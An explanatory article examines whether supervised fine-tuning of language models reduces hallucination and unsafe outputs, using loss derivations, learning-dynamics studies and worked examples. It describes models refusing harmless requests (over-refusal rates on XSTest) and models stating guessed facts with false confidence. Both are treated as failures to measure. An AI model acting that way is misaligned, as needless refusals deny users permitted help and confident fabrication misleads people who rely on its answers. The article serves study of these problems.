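# Can supervised fine-tuning suppress hallucination and unsafe outputs?

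## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what would it mean to suppress an output?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning or behaviour cloning, is a stage in training an AI assistant. Developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text, give it requests paired with good answers, and adjust its parameters until it assigns those answers a high probability. They also hope SFT will stop the model from inventing facts, known as hallucination, and from helping with dangerous requests. Researchers disagree about how far it can do this, because the training set contains no bad answers marked as bad.

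### From base model to assistant

Before SFT, a model goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a completion machine. Given a question, it produces whatever text would plausibly follow, which may be an answer or more questions. Researchers can still get answers from a base model by formatting the prompt suitably. The experiments in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) put each request after the label "User" and leave an "Assistant" label open below it, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Researchers need some method like this to tell what SFT changed, because it lets them compare the model's answers before and after.

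Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the language model writes its own answers and is updated using the reward model's scores. Many developers now add preference training between SFT and RL, in which they train the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer, for example by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

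A more recent recipe follows the same basic steps with far more data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and checkpoints from every stage of training a family of open models. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The SFT set for the Instruct version, meant for everyday chat, has 2,152,112 prompts, of which about 110,000 (5%) come from three safety collections. DPO then used 259,922 prompts, and RL came last. Many of the demonstrated answers come from other language models, including GPT-4.1, rather than people. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and all later training took about nine.

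The stages are not fully separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base training, so their base model has already been trained on something like demonstrations. Their Instruct SFT also starts from a checkpoint that had been through an earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning. SFT is also optional, since their RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. Open checkpoints still let other researchers trace a change in behaviour to a particular stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attempts this for the variety of a model's answers, using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints.

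### One demonstration and its loss

A demonstration is a prompt paired with the answer the model should learn to reproduce. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The training software joins them into one sequence, with a marker before each speaker's part and another at the end of the answer.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, only on the part of that sequence between the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the next user marker. The model still processes the question, but the loss measures only how well it predicts the words of the answer, the full stop and the end marker. Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for excluding the question from the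 loss, which is called masking: the model has to write responses, and training it to predict users' questions would waste effort and could lead it to memorise prompts.

Write $x$ for the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. With parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

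The loss is the sum, over every token in the demonstrated answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The model predicts each token from the demonstrated tokens before it, not from tokens it generated itself.

If each word, the full stop and the end marker are one token each, the French example has eight terms, and only the one for "Paris" concerns the fact. The other seven concern phrasing and length, and all eight have equal weight. No term refers to a wrong answer such as "Lyon", although raising the probability of "Paris" lowers the total probability of the alternatives. The sum also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a demonstration that said "Lyon" would train the model to answer "Lyon" in the same way.

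### Hallucination, and three ways of counting it

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as text that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. Huang and colleagues separate the two failings this definition combines. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, or cannot be verified. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction or a supplied text, or contradicts itself. Even a true statement can be a faithfulness hallucination, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris.

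Studies of SFT mostly count one of three things.

The most intuitive measure is the number of **false claims in a long answer**. A grader splits the answer, such as a biography, into separate statements and checks each against a reference. Splitting is needed because long answers mix true and false statements, sometimes within one sentence. One example from Huang and colleagues is the claim that the construction of the Eiffel Tower in 1889 wiped out the "Parisian tiger", which combines a correct date with an animal that never existed.

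Other studies count **information invented about a supplied text**, such as a detail in a summary that the source doesn't contain. Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" in this narrower sense, and report a rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT had gone through all three training steps, so the lower rate can't be attributed to SFT alone. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a manuscript date that isn't in the reference text.

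The measure most closely tied to SFT is the number of **wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning**. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Before training, they ask the base model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classify a fact as known if the model gets it right every time and unknown if it never does. They keep some known facts out of the training set and ask about them again after training. This measure excludes false answers that the base model already gave.

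These counts can move in different directions. If SFT teaches a model to say "I don't know" more often, its biographies will contain fewer false claims, but its accuracy on facts it previously knew may fall, because "I don't know" is not a correct answer. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) reports that methods that make a model state its stored knowledge more accurately can make it worse at following a supplied text that contradicts that knowledge. Those methods don't change the model's parameters, so the result isn't direct evidence about SFT, but it suggests that measuring only one of these abilities can be misleading.

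General quality is no substitute for any of the three. Kaplan and colleagues ran SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, and a grading model preferred the resulting answers 50.5% of the time, against 38.8% for the base model. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from 0.820 to 0.795, a modest drop that the preference score did not reflect. The result comes from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

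Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in calibration, and users are least likely to catch the confident mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks one class of confident error through the training of the Tülu 3 models and finds that it roughly quadruples after SFT, from 63 cases (0.28%) in the base model to 258 (1.16%), though it remains rare.

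### Unsafe outputs, and the words for declining

An unsafe output is an answer that helps with a harmful request or is itself harmful. This definition is hard to apply. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people might use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when preparing the training data, even where a user asked for something potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Some of the training data therefore favoured behaviour that the evaluation would penalise. A poor safety score after that kind of training would be weak evidence about SFT as a method.

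Graders also define harm differently. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts usable harmful help as compliance even if the answer opens with a warning or a refusal phrase. It counts broken or endlessly repetitive text as neither refusal nor compliance, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. The automatic grader in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* uses a broader definition, labeling answers "harmful" even if they merely repeat the request or begin to comply. Harm rates from two such studies can't be compared without checking what their labels cover.

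Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful, and over-refusal means declining a harmless one. Abstention means saying "I don't know" because the model lacks the answer. Many papers also use "refusal" for abstention. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) calls both kinds refusals in its title, and its grading instructions for factual questions give "I don't know" and a policy refusal the same label.

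| The prompt | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the model knows the answer | Correct answer, usually | Over-refusal or needless abstention |
| Harmless, and the model lacks the answer | Hallucination, usually | Abstention |
| Harmful | Unsafe output | Refusal |

The table doesn't show that abstention is harder to demonstrate correctly than refusal. To refuse correctly, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, but to abstain correctly, it has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer. The same question can therefore call for an answer from one model and "I don't know" from another. The writer of a demonstration can tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but someone has to test the base model to find out whether it knows the birthplace of a minor composer.

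### How strong a claim is "suppress"?

In the weakest sense, suppressing an output means making it **rarer on familiar prompts**, meaning prompts like those in the training set. Developers check this by testing the model on prompts from the same collection that they held back from training.

A more demanding claim is that the output **stays rare on unfamiliar prompts**, such as those in another language, in a role-play, in a long conversation, or from a user trying to get around the training. Testing this requires prompts from a different source than the training prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, for instance, uses 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from two collections to search for opening words that affect whether a base model refuses. It then evaluates on XSTest, a separate set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. New prompts from another research dataset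 are still a much easier test than prompts written by a determined attacker.

The strongest claim is **removal**, which means the model has lost the ability or the tendency to produce the output. No list of prompts can establish this, since an untested prompt might bring the output back. To test for it, researchers have to write the first words of the answer for the model, train it a little further, or examine its internal workings.

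Removal means something different for unsafe outputs than for hallucination. For unsafe outputs, training could remove the dangerous knowledge itself, so that the model cannot explain how to make a weapon. For hallucination, removing the ability to write false sentences makes no sense, because the model could then not write fiction. Training might instead remove the tendency to invent an answer when the model has none. The two aims can conflict, because a model that lost dangerous knowledge but kept the habit of answering would presumably make up the instructions.

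A model that refuses every prompt gives no harmful or false answers, so it would pass a test of any of the three claims that counted only those answers. On the safety side, XSTest tests for excessive refusal by including safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines refusals of safe prompts and compliance with unsafe ones into a single error rate on this set. By this measure, refusing all 450 prompts is worse than complying with all of them, because a model that always refuses is wrong on the 250 safe prompts (56%), while one that always complies is wrong on the 200 unsafe prompts (44%).

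A single figure, however, doesn't show which mistake a model makes, so reporting both rates is more useful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) does this. Three of its safety-tuned models complied with 0%, 3% and 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and with 72%, 77% and 83%, respectively, of the safe requests in XSTest. The model that complied with no harmful requests also complied with the fewest safe ones, but three models are too few to establish a trade-off.

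The same check applies to hallucination. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, a model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false. Ouyang and colleagues therefore report how often answers are truthful and, separately, how often they are both truthful and informative. Any study that teaches a model to abstain similarly needs to report how often the model is wrong when it answers and how often it still answers questions it can answer correctly.

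## Does the next-token loss penalise wrong or harmful answers?

The next-token loss penalises wrong and harmful answers in the sense that it lowers the score of every token the demonstration didn't use. But the size of the penalty depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token, so the loss penalises a true paraphrase or an "I don't know" as much as an equally probable falsehood.

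### The gradient on each token's score

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the demonstrated token is $d$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_d = -z_d + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to a score gives the direction in which training moves that score. The first term contributes −1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The second contributes $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum, which is just $p_k$. The gradient is therefore

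$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = d]$$

where the last symbol equals 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for any other. Gradient descent moves each score the opposite way. With step size $\eta$, the demonstrated token's score rises by $\eta(1 - p_d)$ and every other token's score falls by $\eta p_k$. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that the two sides balance, since the falls add up to exactly the rise.

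Suppose a prompt asks where a minor composer was born, and the demonstration opens with the right city. The model gives that city 0.30 and a plausible but wrong city 0.50. It gives 0.02 to "I", which would open "I don't know", and 0.18 to everything else, treated here as one token. A step of size 0.1 has these effects:

| First token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
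| Correct city (demonstrated) | 0.300 | +0.070 | 0.324 |
| Wrong city | 0.500 | −0.050 | 0.478 |
| "I" | 0.0200 | −0.002 | 0.0201 |
| The rest | 0.180 | −0.018 | 0.178 |

The wrong city's score falls 25 times as far as the score of "I" because the model assigned the wrong city 25 times the probability. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the city is wrong. If the demonstration had started with "I" instead, the same formula would have lowered the correct city's score with a weight of 0.30 and the wrong city's score with a weight of 0.50.

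In the last column, the probability of "I" rose slightly even though its score fell, because the wrong city lost so much probability that softmax spread some of it among the other tokens. If the step is repeated enough times, the correct city's probability approaches 1 and the probabilities of all other tokens, including "I", approach zero.

The loss pushes down each token other than the demonstrated one in proportion to its probability, so it most strongly discourages the mistakes a model is most likely to make. If a base model would open its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 90% of the time, a demonstrated refusal pushes that opening down strongly. But a harmful opening with a probability of 0.001 gets almost no push, and a user who tried the prompt 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

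Some papers describe the loss in ways that seem to contradict this derivation. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) states that it gives "no direct penalty" to tokens outside the demonstrated answer. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the loss as a form of RL with a reward for each token the model picks. The reward is $1/p_d$ for the demonstrated token and zero for every other token. In the birthplace example, the correct city would get a reward of 3.3, while the wrong city and "I" would both get zero.

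These descriptions are consistent with the gradient, since the other tokens' scores fall only because the probabilities have to add up to one. RL could give a negative reward to the wrong city but not to "I". The next-token loss can't make that distinction, so it doesn't provide a negative signal in the sense of lowering an answer's score because someone judged the answer bad.

Li and colleagues instead object that the push makes a model's outputs less varied. In their example, training on "I like coffee" lowers the score of "tea", which is also a sensible word. The simplest form of their alternative method, GEM, lowers the score of only the model's most probable token and stops once the demonstrated token has overtaken it. In the birthplace example, this would lower the wrong city's score, but only because the model happened to rate that city most probable.

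### Equal losses and unequal error rates

The value of the loss on a reference answer doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Suppose two models each give the reference answer a probability of 0.6, but the first puts the remaining 0.4 on a true paraphrase and the second puts it on a falsehood. Both have a loss of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If users sample answers according to these probabilities, the first model is never wrong and the second is wrong 40% of the time.

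The loss can even be higher for a model that makes no mistakes. A third model that assigns probability 0.5 to the reference answer and 0.5 to a true paraphrase has a loss of 0.69, which is worse than the second model's. This matters less if a model always gives its most probable answer, because the second model would then always be right. But chat systems often sample, and on a harder question the most probable answer may be false.

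A developer choosing between checkpoints by their loss on held-out demonstrations could therefore pick the one that makes more errors. The loss also weights all tokens equally, which causes a similar problem within a single answer. As *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out, replacing "calculate" with "determine" in a maths solution leaves the result correct, but another one-word change can make it wrong.

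*KLOD* (2026), which proposes a way to edit individual facts in a model, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the gradient. The loss raises the target's probability without controlling how the remaining probability is spread, and because the model's weights are shared, the uncontrolled changes can accumulate over many edits. The paper's method adds a term that keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens close to their previous values. This protects true paraphrases, but it would also preserve the relative probabilities of false answers.

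### The push acts only along the demonstrated answer

Because the model predicts each token from the demonstrated text before it, the loss compares alternatives only at points along the demonstrated answer. If that answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the loss lowers the score of "Lyon" after "The capital of France is". But suppose the model usually makes this mistake by replying "It's Lyon." The loss lowers the score of "It's" as an opening, because the demonstration begins with "The". It doesn't cover what follows "It's", so it doesn't penalise "Lyon" there. The change to the opening makes the correct reply "It's Paris" less likely by the same factor as "It's Lyon".

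Refusals work the same way. Training on a demonstration that begins "I can't help with that" lowers the score of "Sure" as a first word, but the loss contains no term for the harmful instructions that might follow "Sure".

A training step on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that the training set never contained, because the same weights produce the model's scores in every context. Those probabilities can rise or fall.

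Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. During training, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred reply to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss having no penalty for rejected replies, and they add one. Explicit penalties also have side effects, which a later section covers.

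The missing penalty explains why nothing stopped the rise, but not why there was a rise in the first place. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, supply that part. They ask how one training step on a prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $x_o$. For a single token and a small step size, the answer is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o) \, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

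Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient derived above, the model's probabilities minus the demonstrated token. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the weights that set the scores for one prompt also set the scores for the other. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for the constraint that probabilities add up to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, calls $\mathcal{G}$ the prediction gap, $\mathcal{K}$ similarity and $\mathcal{A}$ normalisation.

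Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 makes it more likely to classify a similar-looking 9 as a 4. The similarity factor measures similarity within the network, which need not match whether a person would consider two answers the same. In HH-RLHF, a rejected reply is usually fluent English in the same conversational style as the preferred one, so training on the preferred reply tends to raise the probability of both.

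For language models, they took 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and ran SFT on the preferred answers for several epochs, or passes through the data. The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts:

| Answer to the training prompt | Change in probability during SFT |
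|---|---|
| The demonstrated answer | Rises throughout |
| A rephrasing of the demonstrated answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The demonstrated answer with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |
| The demonstrated answer to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |

Early in training, the gradient is large, and the spillover raises the probability of anything similar to the demonstration. Once the model gives the demonstrated answer a high probability, the gradient and the spillover shrink. The other answers then become less likely, because probabilities must add up to one and this constraint now outweighs the spillover. Shuffled words resemble the demonstration too little to get the initial increase.

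This might reconcile the result with that of Hong and colleagues, whose curves may show only the early rise, though the experiments also used different models. The later fall is mildly encouraging for SFT, since longer training did eventually make rejected answers less likely, but it also made rephrasings of the preferred answer less likely.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about dangerous content, because a rejected reply in these datasets is only the one that somebody liked less. Ren and Sutherland describe both replies as reasonably good. A similar experiment on pairs where one reply refuses and the other gives usable harmful instructions would be more informative.

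The formula does apply to refusals, where the spillover can cause over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study how training on one prompt affects another, considering only the first token of the answer to keep the calculation manageable. If a model represents XSTest's question about killing a Python process much like a question about killing a person, training it on a refusal of the second should make it more likely to refuse the first.

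### Answers borrowed from other questions

The last row of the table is the most relevant to hallucination. When the model learns the demonstrated answer to question B, that answer also becomes a more likely response to question A, and its probability keeps rising throughout training. It rises because training on A's own answer makes similar text more likely, and training on B's answer makes that exact text more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

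They call this explanation hypothetical, and the caution is justified because they measured log-probabilities and did not count false statements. An answer can become many times more likely and still be too improbable for any user to see.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on small public instruction sets, including LIMA (1,000 examples) and Dolly (15,000), and gave it new questions. One fine-tuned model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest. Ghosh and colleagues traced the first answer to a training example about a basketball tournament in Spokane and the second to one about something very small. The base model had the right knowledge before fine-tuning. When asked what causes the northern lights, a model trained on Dolly explained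 when and where to see them. Its answer closely matched a Dolly example about the best viewing spots in Europe.

Four experts marked as hallucinations the parts of the answers that were false or of no use to the person asking, which is a broader definition than most studies use. About 72% of the marked phrases appeared word for word in the training set. Short phrases can match by coincidence, so the experts also judged whether each phrase came from an example about a related concept. They judged that 87% of 1,000 phrases did for models with all their weights fine-tuned, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases for models trained with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

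Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a hallucinated phrase to its source was difficult even by hand, and that a keyword from the hallucinated answer appeared in the supposed source only 61.6% of the time. The percentages are also shares of the hallucinated phrases, so a model could borrow a smaller share while hallucinating more. But the gap between 87% and 13.9% is large, and an automatic grader also rated the LoRA models higher for factual accuracy. Since both methods minimise the same loss, the difference suggests that borrowing depends heavily on how far training moves the model's weights and is not an unavoidable result of the loss.

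Ghosh and colleagues found that models copy the length of demonstrations too. They asked a model trained on LIMA's long, detailed answers about Einstein's major works after 1915. Its answer started correctly but went on to list invented papers, such as one on the quantum theory of the silver atom. A plausible reason is that a long demonstration contains many places where the model could have stopped, and the loss lowers the score of the end marker at each one, whether or not the model has anything true left to write.

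To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained a second model on the result. Experts compared the two models and found that in 50.5% of cases, only the original model had hallucinated. The comparison is less convincing because the experts' five categories didn't include one for cases where only the second model had hallucinated.

### When good demonstrations are enough

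SFT on correct answers can still reduce wrong ones. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers sum to one, so raising the probability of correct answers leaves less for all others. This argument becomes quite strong with enough varied demonstrations.

Training stops pushing against a true paraphrase once some of the demonstrations use it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the gradient in a general form, $p_k - Q_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to token $k$ and $Q_k$ is the probability the training target assigns to it. For one demonstration, $Q_k$ is either 1 or 0. Averaged over many demonstrations that begin the same way, it is the fraction that continue with token $k$. Training lowers a token's probability only while the model gives it more than that fraction. A falsehood that no demonstrator writes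 has a fraction of zero, so training keeps lowering its probability for as long as any remains.

The two models in the earlier example had equal losses because they were compared on a single demonstration. Their losses differ on a varied set. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators give the reference answer and 40% give the true paraphrase. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that assigns 0.6 to the reference answer, 0.001 to the paraphrase and 0.399 to the falsehood has an average loss of 3.07.

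The argument can be made exact. Averaged over the demonstrators' answers, the loss has two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(Q)$, the entropy, is the part that comes from demonstrators wording things differently, and no model can remove it. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$ is the excess caused by the model's failure to match them. If demonstrators never give a wrong answer, the total probability $w$ that the model gives to wrong answers satisfies

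$$w \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)}$$

An excess loss of 0.05 nats per answer would thus limit wrong answers to about 5%. The same bound applies to harmful answers if every demonstrator refuses every harmful request.

In practice, no one can calculate the excess from the loss, because no one knows the entropy of human wording, which is very large for long answers. Ren and Sutherland report that SFT raised the average log-probability of the demonstrated answers from about −130 to about −90, but −90 is still a probability of about $10^{-39}$. The model assigned nearly all its probability to other texts, and the loss does not show how many of them were true. The guarantee also applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the demonstrations. A model can get a very low loss on its training set by memorising it.

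Limited coverage is the other difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring alternative answers does less harm in pre-training, where the data are vast, than in SFT, where the data are limited in size and coverage. An SFT set with one answer per prompt gives the model no direct evidence of which other answers are acceptable. The model can learn about those only from demonstrations on similar prompts, through the shared weights, so the defence relies on the same spillover that produced the borrowed answers.

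Spillover helps when similar prompts call for similar answers. Requests for help with making weapons all call for a refusal, so each demonstration reinforces the others, and the main risk is that the model also refuses harmless requests that look similar. Spillover can also help in mathematics, where one method solves many problems. Kang et al. (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, link performance on new problems to how often a model got the training problems right before it had memorised their solutions.

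Birthplaces are different because prompts about two minor composers may be nearly identical even though the composers were born in different cities. A demonstration about one composer therefore doesn't help the model answer correctly about the other, and may make the wrong city more likely. The demonstrations all teach the model to name a city. That habit does no harm if the model learned the answer in pre-training, but a demonstrator who knows facts the model hasn't learned will teach it to name a city whether or not it has learned the right one.

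## Why might imitating correct answers teach a model to guess?

Demonrators write answers from their own knowledge, which may include facts the model hasn't learned. When the model is trained to imitate such an answer, it lowers its loss by guessing what a well-informed person would have written, in the same confident wording. Researchers disagree about how much SFT teaches this habit, because the model might memorise the new fact instead.

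### Filling in what the demonstrator could see

The argument applies to any imitator that lacks information the demonstrator had. Write $x$ for the text the demonstrator writes and $h$ for the hidden information. Without $h$, the probability of the text is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The sum runs over every value the hidden information could take. $P(h)$ is how likely that value is given what the imitator knows, and $P(x \mid h)$ is how likely a demonstrator who had seen that value would be to write $x$. The next-token loss trains the model towards $P(x)$, because no better prediction is possible without $h$. Sampling from $P(x)$ is the same as drawing a value of $h$ at random from $P(h)$ and then writing what a demonstrator who had seen that value would write.

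Suppose a model can narrow a composer's birthplace down to Vienna (50%), Prague (30%) or Graz (20%). A demonstrator who has looked it up writes "She was born in Vienna" if that is true, and never "probably Vienna". A model that imitates such demonstrators perfectly will name Vienna half the time, Prague 30% of the time and Graz 20%, and will never hedge. Its probabilities may be well calibrated, but each answer states a city as fact even though the model gives no city more than a 50% chance.

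A demonstrator who rarely needs to ask a clarifying question likewise teaches the model to ask rarely, even if the model needs to ask often. Developers could in theory put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but in practice they will leave something out, and the model will fill the gap with a guess, with no sign that it is one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) made a version of the argument about SFT. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, he treats a base model as containing a graph of facts, and SFT as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph already contains the fact that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration of that answer teaches the model to read it off the graph. But if a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo,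 and the film isn't in the graph, the model learns to produce an answer even when the graph doesn't contain one. Conversely, demonstrating "I don't know" on a question the model could answer would train it to withhold answers.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes what can happen when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make things up. Goldberg argues that trainers can't avoid such demonstrations because they don't know what the model knows.

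Goldberg applies this argument only to questions that a model has to answer from memory, not to summaries of a supplied text or to fiction. A reader objected under the essay that SFT had reduced hallucination in the InstructGPT experiments. In those experiments, Ouyang and colleagues counted details invented about a supplied text, so their figures don't test Goldberg's argument.

Schulman and Goldberg both expected the same problem when the demonstrations come from another model, as Alpaca's did. A student model that lacks some of its teacher's facts still learns to answer as readily as the teacher does. Goldberg adds that the student may learn to abstain on questions it could answer but the teacher couldn't. The Olmo 3 recipe also relies on demonstrations from other models.

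### A demonstrator who knows 95 answers and a model that knows 60

Suppose a demonstrator writes replies to 100 questions about composers' birthplaces. She correctly answers the 95 she knows and writes "I don't know" for the other five. The base model has learned 60 of those 95 answers. Fine-tuning on her replies therefore trains the model to state a fact it has learned in 60 cases, to name a city it has no basis for in 35, and to abstain in five.

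After SFT, the model gets 100 new questions with the same mix. The lowest average loss comes from abstaining wherever the demonstrator would have abstained, so the result depends on what the model can use to predict that:

| What the model can detect | Abstains on the 60 it knows | Abstains on the 40 it doesn't | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| The topics the demonstrator didn't know | 0 | 5 | 35 |
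| Whether it knows the answer itself | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| *What a developer would want* | *0* | *40* | *0* |

With no basis for deciding when to abstain, the model copies the demonstrator's overall rate and abstains on 5% of all questions, including three it could have answered.

If the demonstrator's five gaps have something visible in common, the model can imitate her better. Perhaps all five composers lived before 1400 and left few records. The model then learns to say "I don't know" about medieval composers. Its other 35 gaps are about later composers, for whom it has only seen confident answers.

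The third row is the most surprising, because the model has an internal signal that perfectly separates known from unknown questions. In training, the signal marked 40 questions as unknown, and the demonstrator abstained on five of them. The model therefore minimizes its loss by abstaining on unknown questions with probability 5/40, or 12.5%. Because the demonstrator answered the other 35, the demonstrations train the model to guess even when its signal marks a question as unknown.

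The reverse error, which Schulman also describes, occurs when the model knows more than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator knew 60 answers and the model knew 95, then 35 demonstrations would train the model to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

### Does the model learn the habit or the fact?

The example assumes that the 35 demonstrations teach the model to name a city whether or not it knows the right one, but they might instead teach it those 35 birthplaces.

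A reader, KastanDay, raised this in reply to Goldberg. KastanDay took Schulman to mean a light form of fine-tuning that changes only the last layer or last few layers and so leaves the stored facts alone. Most SFT updates all the weights or uses LoRA. That kind of training would add the missing fact to the graph, much as pre-training does, and KastanDay saw no reason for the model to learn to lie. Another reader, rama100, agreed, pointing out that training on the "Solo" example makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" the next time someone asks, which is what the trainer wants.

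This seems right about questions in the training set, but hallucination is mostly a problem on other questions. A model that has stored 35 birthplaces still lacks thousands of others. The objection holds only if training stores each fact without changing how the model answers similar questions. Ren and Sutherland's results on learning dynamics make that unlikely, because they found that training a model on the answer to one question also made that answer more probable for other questions.

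KastanDay also wondered whether LoRA would do better on factual accuracy. The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that it does. Fully fine-tuned models borrowed far more of their false phrases from related training examples than LoRA models did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. But the experiment measured only this borrowing, not a general willingness to guess.

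A model can both store a new fact and learn the habit of guessing, and the balance between the two may shift during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A later section covers the experiments on this question.

### Can trainers find out what a model knows?

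Goldberg's other premise is that trainers can't see what the model knows. That is usually true when people write demonstrations, but it doesn't have to be. Kaplan and colleagues sorted facts into known and unknown by asking the base model each question several times. The difficulty is mostly practical. The results go out of date as training changes what the model knows, and they apply only to that model, so a public instruction set can't suit every model that developers train on it.

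According to The Decoder, Schulman thinks that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. He recommends including demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error. He thinks SFT would teach the model how to do these things but not when to do them, and he proposes using RL for that.

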